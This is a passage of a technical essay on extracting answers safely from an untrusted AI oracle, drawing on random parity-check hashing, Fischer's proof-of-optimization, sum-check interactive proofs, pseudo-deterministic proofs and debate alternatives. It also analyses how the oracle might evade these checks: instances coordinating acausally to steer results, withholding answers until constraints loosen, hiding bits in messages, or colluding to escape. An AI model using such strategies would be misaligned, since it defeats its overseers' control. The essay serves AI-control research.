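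He had also asked Yudkowsky how anyone could weigh one instance's loss in paperclips against another's gain in human lives. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) later treated this as a bargaining problem among agents with different values and no causal contact. Each agent takes its own cooperation as evidence that similar agents will cooperate too. The model allows for uncertainty about what the others value and addresses how the agents might choose a compromise. If agents reason this way, different goals alone are a weak safeguard.

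### Commitments made before an instance knows its role

Christiano's reply assumes that an instance weighs its options after it has seen its question. Wei Dai pointed out in April 2012 that the instances might commit earlier. Before an instance has found a proof, it doesn't know whether it will be a "winner" or a "loser", and it might agree to cooperate at that point.

Wei Dai referred Christiano to his post *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, which isolates the difficulty. An AI that wants only paperclips learns that the millionth digit of pi is odd, and that it therefore controls a universe that can produce either 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples. Had the digit been even, an AI that wants only staples would have controlled a universe that could produce either 10^20 paperclips or 10^10 staples. The staple-maker now asks for control, arguing that before either knew the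 digit, both would have agreed to swap, since an even chance of 10^20 paperclips beats an even chance of 10^10.

If the paperclip-maker should honour that imaginary agreement, an instance may have to honour a similar one. Wei Dai didn't spell out the roles, but suppose steering requires 20,000 of Christiano's 20 million instances to stay silent when they could have earned the reward. As before, an instance that knows it must make the sacrifice will do so only if G, its gain from successful steering, is greater than R − P. An instance that doesn't yet know its role has a one in 1,000 chance of having to make the sacrifice, so the plan appeals to it if G is greater than (R − P)/1,000.

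With a binding commitment, a much smaller gain is therefore enough. But if G is exactly zero, as Christiano intended for an AI that cares only about which button is pressed first, even an instance that doesn't know its role has no reason to join.

People disagree about whether such commitments are binding. One commenter on Wei Dai's post compared the choice to writing a successor program before knowing the digit. The programmer would want the successor to hand over control, the commenter argued, so a good decision theory should lead to the same action later. Another argued that an informed winner has no reason to give anything away, because the loser has nothing left to offer, but then changed their mind and said they didn't know how to decide. In *Should logical probabilities be updateless too*, a March 2012 discussion, a commenter doubted that a related problem was well defined, since it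 asks what an agent would do after verifying a false statement about pi. Christiano later worked on a variant of Wei Dai's puzzle. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, from September 2013, credits most of its ideas to him and the post's author, and reports an approach that seemed to work.

In 2010, the user cousin_it had raised a different concern, that an AI might assign some probability to a vast range of possible worlds outside its box, work out which of them probably contain similar AIs, and conspire with those AIs. It might even count on help from an AI that aliens had built. This concern is about what an AI believes, and it bears on whether G can be zero. An anonymous commenter objected that such inferences might need unlimited memory and time, and doubted that they were a good guide to what a real superintelligence could do.

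Christiano came to share a version of the concern. In a note added to *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, he wrote that nobody knew how to prove that an AI wanting its reward button pressed would act to get it pressed. The AI might suspect that it was a simulation, and that the real button would be pressed only if the simulated AI held back. He also saw that his proof relied on reasoning similar to the argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, an argument he rejected. In that problem, a reliable predictor has put a large sum in a closed box only if it expects the player to leave a second, smaller prize behind. The contents are already fixed when the player chooses, so taking both always seems to gain something, yet players who take only the closed box end up richer.

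When he withdrew the scheme, he added that his original problem was "not pinned down enough to be challenging rather than incoherent", though the same difficulties arise in better-defined settings, such as an oracle that can tell whether any program will eventually stop. His concession doesn't show that the instances would conspire. To steer, they would need to arrive at the same rule, value something that happens after the punishment, and either value it enough to accept a guaranteed loss or honour a plan they would have made in ignorance. To rule steering out, the operator needs instances for which G is zero, or so small that even a commitment made in advance wouldn't be worthwhile, and nobody in the discussion knew how to guarantee that.

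Jsteinhardt had suggested two repairs along with his objection. The operator could give the instances directly opposed goals, so that no message would suit them all, or ask only questions with a unique answer. If W has a single member, answering as if w* were the only solution is the same as answering honestly.

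## The view that random constraints take the choice away

Most problems have more than one solution, so a verifier can rarely follow jsteinhardt's advice to ask only questions with a unique answer. But it can first shrink the solution set W. The verifier draws a random hash function h, which maps n-bit strings to shorter k-bit strings, and accepts a solution x only if h(x) is all zeros. On average, one solution in 2^k meets this condition. The oracle can still lie about the remaining solutions, but it cannot choose which ones remain.

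### Random parity checks

A completely random function would be the ideal hash, but nobody could write it down. Bun (2023), in *Lecture Notes 18*, points out that its table of values takes k × 2^n bits. A weaker kind of randomness is enough. A family of hash functions is *pairwise independent* if, for any two different strings x and y and any two k-bit outputs a and b, a function h drawn at random from the family satisfies

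Pr[h(x) = a and h(y) = b] = 2^(−2k).

Each string is therefore equally likely to go to any of the 2^k outputs, and knowing where h sends one string gives no information about where it sends any other single string. The definition allows correlations among the outputs of three or more strings.

Parity checks are such a family. To make a check, the verifier tosses a coin for each variable to decide whether to include it, then one more coin to decide whether the included variables must contain an even or an odd number of 1s. Using k independent checks gives a k-bit hash, with a 0 for each check that the string passes.

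To see why this is pairwise independent, take a position where x has a 1 and y has a 0. A coin toss decides whether to include that variable, and including it flips the parity for x but not for y, so the two strings are equally likely to get the same result or different ones. The last coin toss flips both results or neither, which makes all four combinations equally likely. With 300 variables, each check takes 301 coin tosses, so 40 checks take 12,040.

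The formula from the earlier sections has the solutions 010, 011, 101 and 111. A check that requires an even number of 1s in x2 and x3 keeps 011 and 111. A second check on x1 and x2 then leaves only 111 if it requires an even number of 1s, and only 011 if it requires an odd number. With two random checks, this formula has exactly one solution left 42% of the time, none 32% and several 26%. Even if an oracle favors 111, that solution has a one in four chance of passing both random checks.

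### Valiant and Vazirani's isolation method

This technique comes from *NP is as easy as detecting unique solutions* (Valiant and Vazirani, 1986), which showed that NP-complete problems are not hard because of the wide variation in their number of solutions, from none to exponentially many. The paper used random constraints to turn a satisfiable formula into one with a single solution. An unsatisfiable formula stays unsatisfiable, since constraints never create solutions. An efficient way to tell formulas with one solution from formulas with none would therefore give an efficient randomised algorithm for SAT in general.

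In the proof in Trevisan's *Notes for Lecture 5* (2008), W has at least 2^j but fewer than 2^(j+1) members, and the verifier uses k = j + 2 checks. A given solution x passes them all with probability 2^(−k). If it does, each other solution still passes with probability 2^(−k), by pairwise independence, so the chance that any of them passes is at most (|W| − 1)/2^k, which is less than 1/2. So x is the only solution to pass with probability at least 2^(−k−1). At most one solution can be the only one to pass, so these probabilities add over all of W, and the probability that exactly one solution passes is at least 2^j × 2^(−j−3) = 1/8.

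The proof assumes that the verifier has an estimate of |W| that is correct to within a factor of two. Without one, the verifier can choose k at random, and Bun shows that this still works with probability at least 1/(8n). *Near-Inverse-Linear Barriers for Explicit Affine Witness Isolation* (Ben Daniel, 2026) gives evidence that no efficient method of this form has a much higher probability of success.

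When the checks leave exactly one solution, the oracle can only reveal it or make the search fail. Christiano's fast version relied on this.

### Adding the checks to the formula

The oracle answers questions about formulas, so the verifier has to write the parity checks as clauses. Writing a long check directly takes far too many clauses. A clause that contains all r variables of a check rules out only one of the 2^(r−1) assignments with the wrong parity, and a clause that contains fewer would also rule out assignments with the right parity. A typical check on a 300-variable formula involves about 150 variables, so it would need 2^149 clauses.

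Trevisan avoids this with extra variables that keep a running total. The first extra variable equals the first variable in the check, the second records whether the check's first two variables contain an odd number of 1s, and so on. The final total must match the required parity. Each step takes about four short clauses, so 40 checks add roughly 24,000. The original variables determine all the running totals, so the extra variables don't change the number of solutions.

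The full procedure is then as follows.

1. Draw k parity checks at random and add them to F.
2. Ask whether the enlarged formula has a satisfying assignment.
3. If the answer is yes, find x1 to xn with prefix queries about the enlarged formula.
4. Test the finished string against F and against all k checks.

The oracle sees the checks because they are part of every question, but it still can't get a solution that fails one of them past step 4. False "no" answers in step 3 can steer the search only among solutions that pass every check. The verifier must toss the coins itself, because an oracle that could influence them could arrange for w* to pass.

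This procedure is an exception to the earlier argument that an oracle can steer any search by answering as if w* were the only solution. That argument assumes the search is good at finding a lone solution, and this one is deliberately bad at it. If w* were the only solution, it would pass the checks with probability 2^(−k), so an oracle that answers as if it were can steer the search to w* only with that probability. The verifier can accept rarely finding a lone solution when W is large, because some other solution will probably pass.

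### Removing the answers the oracle wants

Isolation requires k to closely match the size of W. *How to safely use an optimizer* (Fischer, LessWrong, March 29, 2024) proposed a less strict use of the same hashing, in which many acceptable answers may survive as long as none of them serves the oracle's own ends.

Fischer's oracle is a powerful but untrustworthy optimiser that returns whole answers instead of single bits. A trusted program checks that the answer is good enough and that its hash is zero. Fischer called the technique "proof-of-optimization", after the proof-of-work puzzles used in blockchains, in which computers look for an input whose hash meets some condition.

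Let W be the set of acceptable answers and D the part of W that would serve the oracle's own purposes. The argument needs D to be far smaller than W. Fischer thought this a safe assumption, on the grounds that an answer highly optimised for some other goal must be rare. In the comments, he gave the example of a hidden backdoor that exploits a compiler bug, which very few valid implementations of a program should contain. (Other commenters objected that ordinary answers to an ambitious request may be unsafe too.)

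The hash sends each answer to one of m values, so each answer survives with probability 1/m. With k parity checks, m is 2^k. This can go wrong if a member of D survives or if no acceptable answer does.

For D, the chance that at least one member survives is no greater than the sum of their individual chances:

Pr[some member of D survives] ≤ |D|/m.

For W, let N be the number of acceptable answers that survive. Its average is μ = |W|/m. Since the hash is pairwise independent, the variance of N is the sum of the variances of the separate answers, which is |W| × (1/m) × (1 − 1/m), or slightly less than μ. Chebyshev's inequality says that a random quantity lands at a distance t or more from its average with probability at most its variance divided by t². If N is zero, it is μ away from its average, so

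Pr[no acceptable answer survives] ≤ μ/μ² = m/|W|.

*How to safely use an optimizer* proves both bounds this way. Suppose there are 2^60 acceptable answers, the oracle wants 2^20 of them, and m is 2^40. Then |D|/m and m/|W| are both 2^(−20), or about one in a million. The table covers other values of m.

| m | Chance that some member of D survives | Chance that nothing in W survives | Average number of survivors |
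|---|---|---|---|
| 2^50 | at most 2^(−30) | at most 2^(−10) | 2^10 |
| 2^40 | at most 2^(−20) | at most 2^(−20) | 2^20 |
| 2^30 | at most 2^(−10) | at most 2^(−30) | 2^30 |
| 2^20 | no useful bound | at most 2^(−40) | 2^40 |

Any m between 2^30 and 2^50 keeps both risks below about one in a thousand. Fischer called this a "wide target to hit", though he admitted he didn't know exactly how to choose m in practice.

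D and W count strings, so the same answer with different padding is counted more than once. Suppose the answers are programs and each may include a comment with 50 freely chosen bits. An oracle with a single dangerous program can then try 2^50 comments, and about 2^10 of them will pass a hash with m = 2^40. The padding multiplies D and W by the same factor, so the method still works, but the verifier in the example would have to raise m from 2^40 to 2^90. Requiring programs to follow a standard form, with no comments and fixed variable names, would reduce both D and W.

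The hash also makes the problem harder for the oracle. An oracle that could only generate acceptable answers and test their hashes would need about a trillion attempts when m is 2^40. A commenter worried that this might require building a stronger, and therefore more dangerous, system than the task itself needs. Fischer replied that it may be hard to find the weakest system that is strong enough, especially if systems pretend to be weaker than they are.

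Fischer also pointed out that removing every member of D is a standard meant for an all-powerful oracle. Against a limited one, it may be enough if the surviving members are too hard to find. This assumes that the hash makes dangerous answers harder to find at least as fast as it makes acceptable ones harder to find, which Fischer said he hadn't explored in detail.

### Silence and retries

Neither bound covers an oracle that has an acceptable answer but withholds it. If no member of D survives, an oracle whose only goal is an answer in D gains nothing by answering. It can stay silent or, in the one-bit version, answer no to the opening question, in case the verifier tries again.

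The verifier might try again with a fresh hash and the same m. Each draw lets a member of D through with probability at most |D|/m, so over T draws the risk is at most

T × |D|/m.

In the worked case, 1,000 draws raise the limit from one in a million to about one in a thousand. After 2^20 draws, the limit reaches 1, and the chance that a member of D has survived at least once is about 63%. But at ten minutes a draw, as in Christiano's scheme, the oracle would have to stay silent for about 20 years.

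Lowering m is much faster. If the verifier halves m after every silence, m falls from 2^40 to 2^20 in 20 halvings, which take a little over three hours at the same pace. The upper bound |D|/m is then 1, so it rules nothing out. On average one member of D survives, and a slightly sharper version of the Chebyshev calculation shows that at least one does with probability greater than 1/2. After ten more halvings, m is 2^10, and applying the bound for W to D shows that a dangerous answer is available to the oracle with probability at least 1 − 2^(−10).

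A verifier that keeps lowering m until it gets an answer also removes its protection against steering. Once m reaches 1, every solution passes, so the verifier would eventually find a solution even if only one existed. An oracle can therefore make it output w* by answering as if w* were the only solution.

A verifier that gets no answer may be tempted to try again with a smaller m. Fischer warned that this "could be very dangerous" if the oracle is withholding answers until the constraint is weak enough. A commenter suggested starting with a huge m and slowly lowering it, so that a long run of failures would end with a proof the oracle had almost no freedom in choosing. This works if the oracle answers as soon as it can. When Fischer objected that it might be withholding answers, the commenter replied that one should then give up on using the oracle.

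To follow that advice, the verifier has to recognise withholding. In the worked case it can do so almost with certainty, provided the oracle can find any surviving answer and |W| really is 2^60. An honest oracle would then be silent at m = 2^40 with probability below one in a million, so the verifier should stop after the first silence. But if the verifier has overestimated |W|, or the oracle can't do the task, the oracle may be silent without withholding anything, and in those cases lowering m looks reasonable.

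Fischer's remedy was to compare the results of several different oracles, or of one oracle modified depending on how it performs. If one oracle produces an answer where another produced none, the operators know that an answer existed and can scrap or retrain the oracle that failed to give it. Fischer conceded in a footnote that this fails if all sufficiently capable oracles adopt the same deceptive strategy. They might do so without communicating, like Christiano's instances, if some recognisable property separates the problems to refuse from those to solve.

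Another commenter noted that each decision to answer or not still gives the oracle one bit of influence. The commenter thought that scrapping every silent oracle might stop this, unless the replacements joined a plan to escape and later reward their predecessors. Fischer agreed, and added that the oracle could have much more influence if people let it trick them into asking many questions, changing the questions or lowering m. But he thought coordination would be hard, because each oracle would have to predict, for all kinds of questions, whether humans helped by other oracles had already found the answer or estimated the size of the sets involved.

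### Sampling at random from the good answers

The choice of m also determines how closely the method resembles quantilization, a proposal for making optimisers less dangerous. Instead of taking the highest-scoring option, a quantilizer picks at random from the best-scoring fraction, according to a base distribution that gives each option's probability without any optimisation. Extreme options that happen to score well are unlikely to be picked, because they are rare in the base distribution.

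Fischer observed that setting m equal to |W| leaves about one acceptable answer, chosen at random. This approximates a quantilizer with a uniform base distribution and W as its top fraction. For a different base distribution, the verifier can weight each answer and make its chance of survival depend on that weight.

In Trevisan's proof, each solution is the only survivor with a probability between 2^(−k−1) and 2^(−k), so none is more than twice as likely as another to be singled out. Gharibian and Kamminga (2024), in *BQP, meet NP*, define a stricter property called almost-uniform isolation. Given that exactly one solution remains, each solution must have a probability of at most (1 + ε)/|W| of being the one left, where the constant ε sets the permitted unevenness. Their search-to-decision reduction for quantum computers uses isolation. It estimates |W|, adds a suitable hash and then extracts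 the surviving solution with one quantum query. The whole search takes a number of queries proportional to log n, far fewer than the prefix-query algorithm.

Gharibian and Kamminga also obtain random solutions by shuffling the possible strings, running an ordinary search on the shuffled strings and undoing the shuffle. If the oracle answers honestly, every solution is equally likely. A steering oracle that can see the shuffle would direct the search to w*'s new position. Hashing gives better protection because it removes solutions instead of moving them.

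With a smaller m, the survivors are still a random sample of W, but the oracle can choose any of them. In the worked case, m = 2^40 leaves about a million answers, so the result can be as bad as the worst of a million random draws. At m = 2^20, about 2^40 answers remain. Since one acceptable answer in 2^40 belongs to D, the sample is expected to contain about one answer from D, which the oracle can choose.

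With m = |W| = 2^60, the risk from D falls to 2^(−40) per draw, but an honest oracle will often be silent because nothing survives. This would happen about 37% of the time with a completely random hash, and always less than 50% of the time with parity checks. A verifier can allow for this by deciding in advance to make up to 100 draws, all with the same m. An honest oracle that can find any survivor will almost certainly have an answer for at least one of them, while an oracle that waits for a member of D to survive has less than one chance in eight billion of getting one.

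## The view that the oracle must prove its no answers

Random constraints limit what the oracle can gain from false "no" answers but still allow them. A stricter verifier could refuse to act on any "no" that comes without proof. The oracle can steer the search only by giving false "no" answers, so it cannot choose the solution if it has to prove each one.

If the oracle proves every no answer, the prefix-query algorithm returns the alphabetically first solution, as it does with a truthful oracle. The yes answers need no proof, because the final check catches a false yes.

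The verifier writes a 1 only after a no answer, so the oracle has to give one proof for each 1 in the output. In the three-variable example, a truthful oracle leads the verifier to 010 and has to prove only that no solution begins with 00. To steer the verifier to 111, an oracle would have to prove three no answers, two of them false. Shuffling the variables was useless against a steering oracle, but it is useful here because the verifier's order determines which solution comes out.

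### Interactive proofs for search problems

A no answer probably has no short written certificate in general, but the verifier can still get strong evidence for it by questioning the oracle. The MIT lecture notes *SumCheck* (2026) trace the idea to Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, who changed the ordinary notion of a proof in two ways in the mid-1980s. They let the verifier exchange messages with a prover instead of reading a finished text, and they let the verifier toss coins and accept a small risk of error.

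In such an interactive proof, an honest prover convinces the verifier of a true claim with probability at least 2/3. No prover, however powerful, can convince the verifier of a false claim with probability above 1/3. These thresholds are arbitrary, because the verifier can repeat the exchange and take the majority outcome, which quickly makes errors very rare.

Goldwasser, Grossman and Holden adapted this to search problems in *Pseudo-deterministic Proofs*. Their definition requires that every instance x with a solution has one particular solution s(x) such that

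1. some prover makes the verifier output s(x) with probability at least 2/3, and
2. whatever the prover does, the verifier outputs either s(x) or nothing with probability at least 2/3.

If x has no solution, the verifier must output nothing with probability at least 2/3, again whatever the prover does. The name refers to randomised algorithms that almost always give the same output, as a deterministic algorithm would. Condition 2 protects against steering, because an oracle can make the verifier output some other solution w* only through an error, and repetition makes errors rare.

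The same worry applies to an authority that publishes a prime number for everyone to use in encryption, since it could pick one that it secretly knows to be weak. *Pseudo-deterministic Proofs* suggests that the authority could prove that its prime is the canonical choice, so users would know it had not been free to choose a weak one.

### Turning a no into a sum

The standard way to prove a no for SAT is the sum-check protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan devised. It starts by turning the formula into a polynomial with three replacements:

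- "not a" becomes 1 − a
- "a and b" becomes a × b
- "a or b" becomes a + b − a × b

When every variable is 0 or 1, the polynomial equals 1 if the formula is true and 0 if it is false. Adding up its values over all assignments therefore counts the solutions. The running example, (x1 or x2) and (not x1 or x3), becomes

(x1 + x2 − x1x2)(1 − x1 + x1x3),

and its eight values add up to 4. To answer no is to claim that the sum is 0.

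The verifier can't add up 2^300 values, but it can use the polynomial's values at numbers other than 0 and 1. These values have no logical meaning, but they are useful because two different one-variable polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d points. If the prover sends the wrong polynomial, that polynomial differs from the correct one at almost every point, so checking a random point will probably reveal the error.

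All the arithmetic is modulo a prime p, which means keeping only the remainder after division by p. The prime has to be larger than the number of assignments, because otherwise a positive number of solutions might leave remainder 0. Each round deals with one variable.

1. The oracle has claimed that the sum is C, which is 0 for a no. It adds up the polynomial over all 0/1 values of every variable except the next one, and sends the result, a polynomial g in that one variable.
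2. The verifier checks that the degree of g is not too high and that g(0) + g(1) = C.
3. The verifier draws a random number t from 0 to p − 1, sends it to the oracle and puts t in place of the variable. The oracle is now committed to the claim that the remaining sum is g(t).
4. They repeat this for the next variable, with g(t) in the role of C. Once every variable has a number, the verifier evaluates the original polynomial at those numbers and compares the result with the oracle's last claim.

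### Catching the false no about x1 = 0

Suppose the oracle is steering the search toward 101 or 111. It must then answer no when asked whether any solution begins with 0. With x1 = 0, the polynomial reduces to x2. Its sum over the four assignments to x2 and x3 is 2, because 010 and 011 are both solutions, but the oracle claims that the sum is 0. To keep the numbers small, let p be the prime 101, and let the verifier allow degree at most 1 in each variable.

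| Variable | Correct polynomial | What the oracle sends | Verifier's check | Random number | Value now claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x2 | 2x2 | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0, passes | 5 | 0 (correct: 10) |
| x3 | 5 | 1 − 2x3 | 1 + (−1) = 0, passes | 30 | 42 (correct: 5) |

The correct polynomial for x2, which is 2x2, would give 0 + 2 = 2 and reveal the lie immediately, so the oracle sends the zero polynomial instead. This passes the check but agrees with 2x2 only at 0, so unless the verifier draws 0, the oracle has to defend another false claim in the next round. The verifier draws 5, and the oracle sends a line that equals the correct value, 5, only at 99. The verifier then draws 30, where the line gives −59, or 42 modulo 101. It evaluates x2 at x2 = 5 and x3 = 30, gets 5 instead of 42, and rejects the no answer.

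The oracle had two chances of about one in 101 each, so this lie succeeds about 2% of the time. MIT's notes prove the general bound in the same way. A false claim can turn into a true one only in a round where the polynomial sent and the correct one agree at the random number. With degree at most d this happens with probability at most d/p, so over m rounds the risk is at most

m × d/p.

The risk of accepting a false no is tiny with a realistic prime p. Suppose a formula has 300 variables and 1,200 clauses of three entries each. A variable's degree is at most the number of times it appears, so the degrees add up to at most 3,600 and the risk is at most 3,600/p. Since p must exceed 2^300 anyway, the risk is below 2^(−288).

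### What each proven no costs

For the same formula, a proof that covers all 300 variables takes 300 rounds, and the oracle sends about 1.2 million bits to prove a one-bit answer. If the alphabetically first solution were all 1s, the verifier would need 300 proofs. The proofs get shorter as the verifier fixes more variables, but together they take 44,850 rounds.

The verifier can combine the proofs of the no answers into one. It first asks the oracle for its solution w, then for a proof that no assignment satisfying F comes before w in alphabetical order. An assignment comes before w if it has a 0 at some position where w has a 1 and agrees with w at every earlier position. The verifier can write this condition into the formula, so a single sum-check of 300 rounds is enough.

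The oracle's own work is much harder to reduce. To compute its opening message directly in the example, the oracle must add up 2^300 values. It needs only polynomial memory, because it can keep a running total, but it may need exponential time. In effect, the oracle has to count solutions, and being able to tell whether one exists may not be enough for that.

This view fits the oracles of complexity theory better than the AI Christiano had in mind. Suppose his AI finds a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that is 10 million bits long, and the operator wants to know that no shorter one exists. Sum-check can establish this in principle, although Christiano doubted that a short written proof of it exists. But the direct method requires adding more than 2^9,999,999 values. An AI that has looked for a shorter proof and found none can honestly report that, but sum-check can't prove that its search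 failed.

The oracle's messages are also a risk, because they are text written by the AI, and Christiano's slow scheme let no such text past the filter. A filter can solve this by acting as the verifier. It draws the random numbers, does the arithmetic, discards the polynomials and reports one bit indicating whether the proof succeeded. It must keep each random number secret until the oracle has sent the matching polynomial, because an oracle that knew the number in advance could send a wrong polynomial that has the right value at that point.

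### Proofs with only one successful strategy

Even when the output must be a canonical solution, a prover might be able to convince the verifier of it with many different messages, and could hide information in its choice among them. Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum studied a stricter kind of protocol, the unambiguous interactive proof, in which the prover has only one successful strategy.

Sum-check is unambiguous apart from its small error. Suppose the oracle is defending a true no but sends a polynomial other than the correct one in some round. For all but d of the p possible random numbers, it has just replaced a true claim with a false one, and it will probably fail later, like any oracle with a false claim. It therefore can't hide a message in its 1.2 million bits without ruining its own proof. The author of a written mathematical proof has far more freedom. (An observer who saw the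 whole exchange could still learn something from the round in which a proof failed, which is another reason for the filter to report only one bit.)

### Why a short certificate is probably not enough

Hundreds of rounds would be unnecessary if the oracle could attach a short certificate showing that its solution is the chosen one. The alphabetically first solution has no obvious certificate of this kind, but perhaps a cleverer rule would choose solutions that have one.

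Hemaspaandra, Naik, Ogihara and Selman gave strong evidence in 1996 that no rule works. They proved that if every satisfiable formula had one chosen solution with a short certificate that no other solution could have, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. This hierarchy is a series of problem classes. One of its lowest levels, NP, contains questions of the form "is there a y that passes this check?" The next level includes questions such as "is there a y such that every z passes this check?", and each further level adds another alternation between "there is" and "every". A collapse would mean that beyond some level, more alternations add no new problems, whereas most complexity theorists expect every level to add some.

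*Beautiful Structures* (Hemaspaandra, 2014) explains the difficulty with an imaginary machine that splits into one branch for each assignment, on which finding every solution appears to be easier than finding one. Each branch can check its own assignment, so together the branches easily output all the solutions. To output only the alphabetically first solution, a branch would have to know whether another branch had found an earlier one, and the branches cannot communicate.

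The proof turns certificates for chosen solutions into certificates for unsatisfiability. *The Consequences of Eliminating NP Solutions* (Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra, 2006) presents the proof as a tutorial.

1. Take two formulas A and B with separate variables, and form "A or B". If either is satisfiable, the combined formula has a chosen solution, which satisfies A, B or both. Call A the winner if the solution satisfies A, and otherwise B. An unsatisfiable formula can never beat a satisfiable one, and the certificate proves who won.
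2. Let all satisfiable formulas of n bits play each other in this way. On average a formula loses half its matches, so at least one formula loses half or more. Put it on a list, remove every formula that beat it, and repeat with the rest. There are at most 2^n formulas and each step removes at least half of them, so the list has at most n entries. Every satisfiable formula of that length is on the list or beats something on it.
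3. To prove that some other formula C of n bits is unsatisfiable, show the certificates of its matches against everything on the list. If C loses them all, it cannot be satisfiable.

For formulas of 1,000 bits, 1,000 short certificates would thus prove any correct no answer. The verifier would also need the list, which is the same for every formula of that length, and the proof would include a solution to each entry to show that the entry is satisfiable. If unsatisfiable formulas had short proofs, even ones that relied on such a list, the hierarchy would collapse to its second level. Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra add that the same collapse follows from being able to choose in this way for problems that never have more than two solutions, so the obstacle is not that W may be enormous.

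### Why a few rounds are probably not enough either

*Pseudo-deterministic Proofs* extends the result to interactive proofs with a constant number of rounds, regardless of the formula's length. If an NP-complete problem had a pseudo-deterministic proof of this kind, the hierarchy would collapse to its third level.

To remove the interaction, the argument first compresses a constant-round protocol until the verifier sends one random string and the prover sends one reply. Repetition then reduces the chance of error for each formula to below 2^(−n). There are at most 2^n formulas of n bits, so these chances add up to less than 1, and at least one random string works for every formula. With that string fixed in advance, the verifier no longer needs randomness, and the prover's reply becomes a short certificate for one chosen solution. The tournament argument then applies with small changes.

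Forcing a canonical SAT solution by proof therefore probably takes more rounds as the formula grows, as in sum-check. The theorem does not rule out the random constraints of the previous section, because they may single out a different solution in each run. A pseudo-deterministic proof must reach the same solution in nearly every run, which is more than is needed just to prevent steering.

### Graph isomorphism, where a few rounds are enough

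Two graphs are isomorphic if their vertices can be matched so that the edges match too. Such a matching is called an isomorphism, and there may be many. For example, there are 600 between two rings of 300 vertices each. *Pseudo-deterministic Proofs* gives a constant-round protocol that forces the verifier to output one particular isomorphism. The protocol works because a "no" answer, meaning that two graphs are not isomorphic, has a very short interactive proof.

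Suppose the prover claims that two graphs are not isomorphic. The verifier secretly picks one at random, shuffles its vertices and asks the prover which graph the result came from. If the claim is true, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If it is false, the shuffled graph could equally well have come from either, so the prover guesses correctly only half the time. The chance that a false claim passes 40 such tests is about one in a trillion.

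To prove that an isomorphism is the first in alphabetical order, the prover sends the whole matching. It must then show, for each vertex, that no isomorphism agrees with the matching on all earlier vertices but maps this one to a lower-numbered partner. The verifier checks each claim with the same shuffling test, but keeps the already matched vertices fixed and shuffles only the others.

Two copies of the path 1–2–3 have two isomorphisms between them. One sends each vertex to itself, and the other swaps 1 and 3. To make the search return the swap, the oracle has to prove that no isomorphism sends vertex 1 to vertex 1. The verifier picks one of the copies, leaves vertex 1 in place, shuffles the other two vertices and asks which copy it picked. Either way, vertex 1 is at the end of a path and the other labels are random, so the oracle can only guess.

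A graph with n vertices has at most n(n − 1)/2 such claims, and the verifier can test them all at once. If the matching is wrong, at least one claim is false at the first vertex where it differs from the canonical matching.

This test needs secret coin tosses, whereas in sum-check the verifier reveals every random number it draws. But the prover can be much weaker, since in another version of the protocol it only needs to be able to solve graph isomorphism. Goemans, Goldwasser and Holden (2020) point out in *Fine Grained Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* that graph isomorphism can be solved in quasi-polynomial time, which grows only somewhat faster than polynomial time.

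In that version the prover sends any isomorphism, together with a set of symmetries that generates all the symmetries of one graph, and proves that none are missing. The verifier then computes the canonical isomorphism itself. The prover can choose which generating set to send, but every choice leads to the same result, so the protocol is pseudo-deterministic but not unambiguous.

*Pseudo-deterministic Proofs* also shows that a search problem has a constant-round proof of this kind exactly when a polynomial-time algorithm could solve it by asking yes/no questions for which both a yes and a no have constant-round proofs. Given such an algorithm, the prover works out in advance every question it will ask and proves all the answers at once. Given a pseudo-deterministic proof, an algorithm can ask for the canonical solution bit by bit, and the prover can use that proof to prove each bit.

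### Cheaper proofs for easier problems

Goemans and colleagues looked for "doubly efficient" proofs, which are practical for both the prover and the verifier. If solving a problem takes T steps, the prover may take a number of steps polynomial in T, while the verifier's time must grow more slowly than T. They considered only problems that can be solved in polynomial time and have efficient proofs both that a solution exists and that none does.

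One example is 3-SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. For a list of n numbers, the prover takes about n² steps, as does the simplest method of solving the problem, and the verifier takes about n^1.5. Ignoring smaller factors, a list of a million numbers takes the prover roughly a trillion steps and the verifier a billion. The verifier finds the lexicographically first such triple.

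Another is linear programming, which means maximising a quantity subject to linear constraints, as a factory does when it plans the most profitable use of its materials. Every such problem has a dual, a partner problem whose solutions give upper bounds on the best possible value. A dual solution whose bound equals the value a plan achieves proves that no better plan exists. SAT lacks this kind of proof for its no answers. Several plans may be equally good, so Goemans and colleagues change the problem slightly to break ties in favour of the alphabetically last plan. With d variables and constraints, checking takes about d² steps, fewer than the best solver known in 2020. Both proofs consist of a single message. Their existence doesn't conflict with the collapse theorem, which concerns NP-complete problems.

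### When people decide what counts as a solution

All these proofs need an exact description of what counts as a solution. If a lawyer has to judge whether each passage of a contract is acceptable, there is no formula to turn into a polynomial. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) studies proofs about computations that consult a trusted source, such as human judgement or a database. The paper calls this source the oracle, and the untrusted AI is its prover. The verifier can also consult the source, but far less often than the full computation does.

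Others working on AI safety had mostly turned to debate, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. Chen and colleagues object that debate requires two equally capable AIs, one of them honest, and they wanted a proof that needs only one. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had shown that this is impossible in general. If the result depends on every answer from the oracle being right, the verifier has to check every answer.

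Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the computation is robust, meaning its result stays the same even if a fraction ε of the source's answers are wrong. In their simplest protocol, the prover commits to the list of questions and answers by sending a short cryptographic fingerprint of it. The prover then proves that the computation gives the claimed result with those answers, and reveals 2/ε randomly chosen entries, which the verifier checks with the source. If ε is 1%, this takes 200 checks, even if the computation used a million answers. When more than 1% of the answers are wrong, the chance that all 200 checks pass is at most about 13%, and the verifier can lower it by repeating the procedure.

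The fingerprint protects only against a prover that cannot find two lists with the same fingerprint. Finding them is an NP search problem, so an oracle that can solve all NP search problems could cheat. Chen and colleagues also give versions that hold against provers with unlimited computing power, but these require more work from the verifier.

Another protocol works for sources whose answers follow a polynomial of low degree, and any database can be encoded this way. The verifier then needs to consult the source only once, at a random point, because two different low-degree polynomials rarely agree there. This protocol also relies on cryptography.

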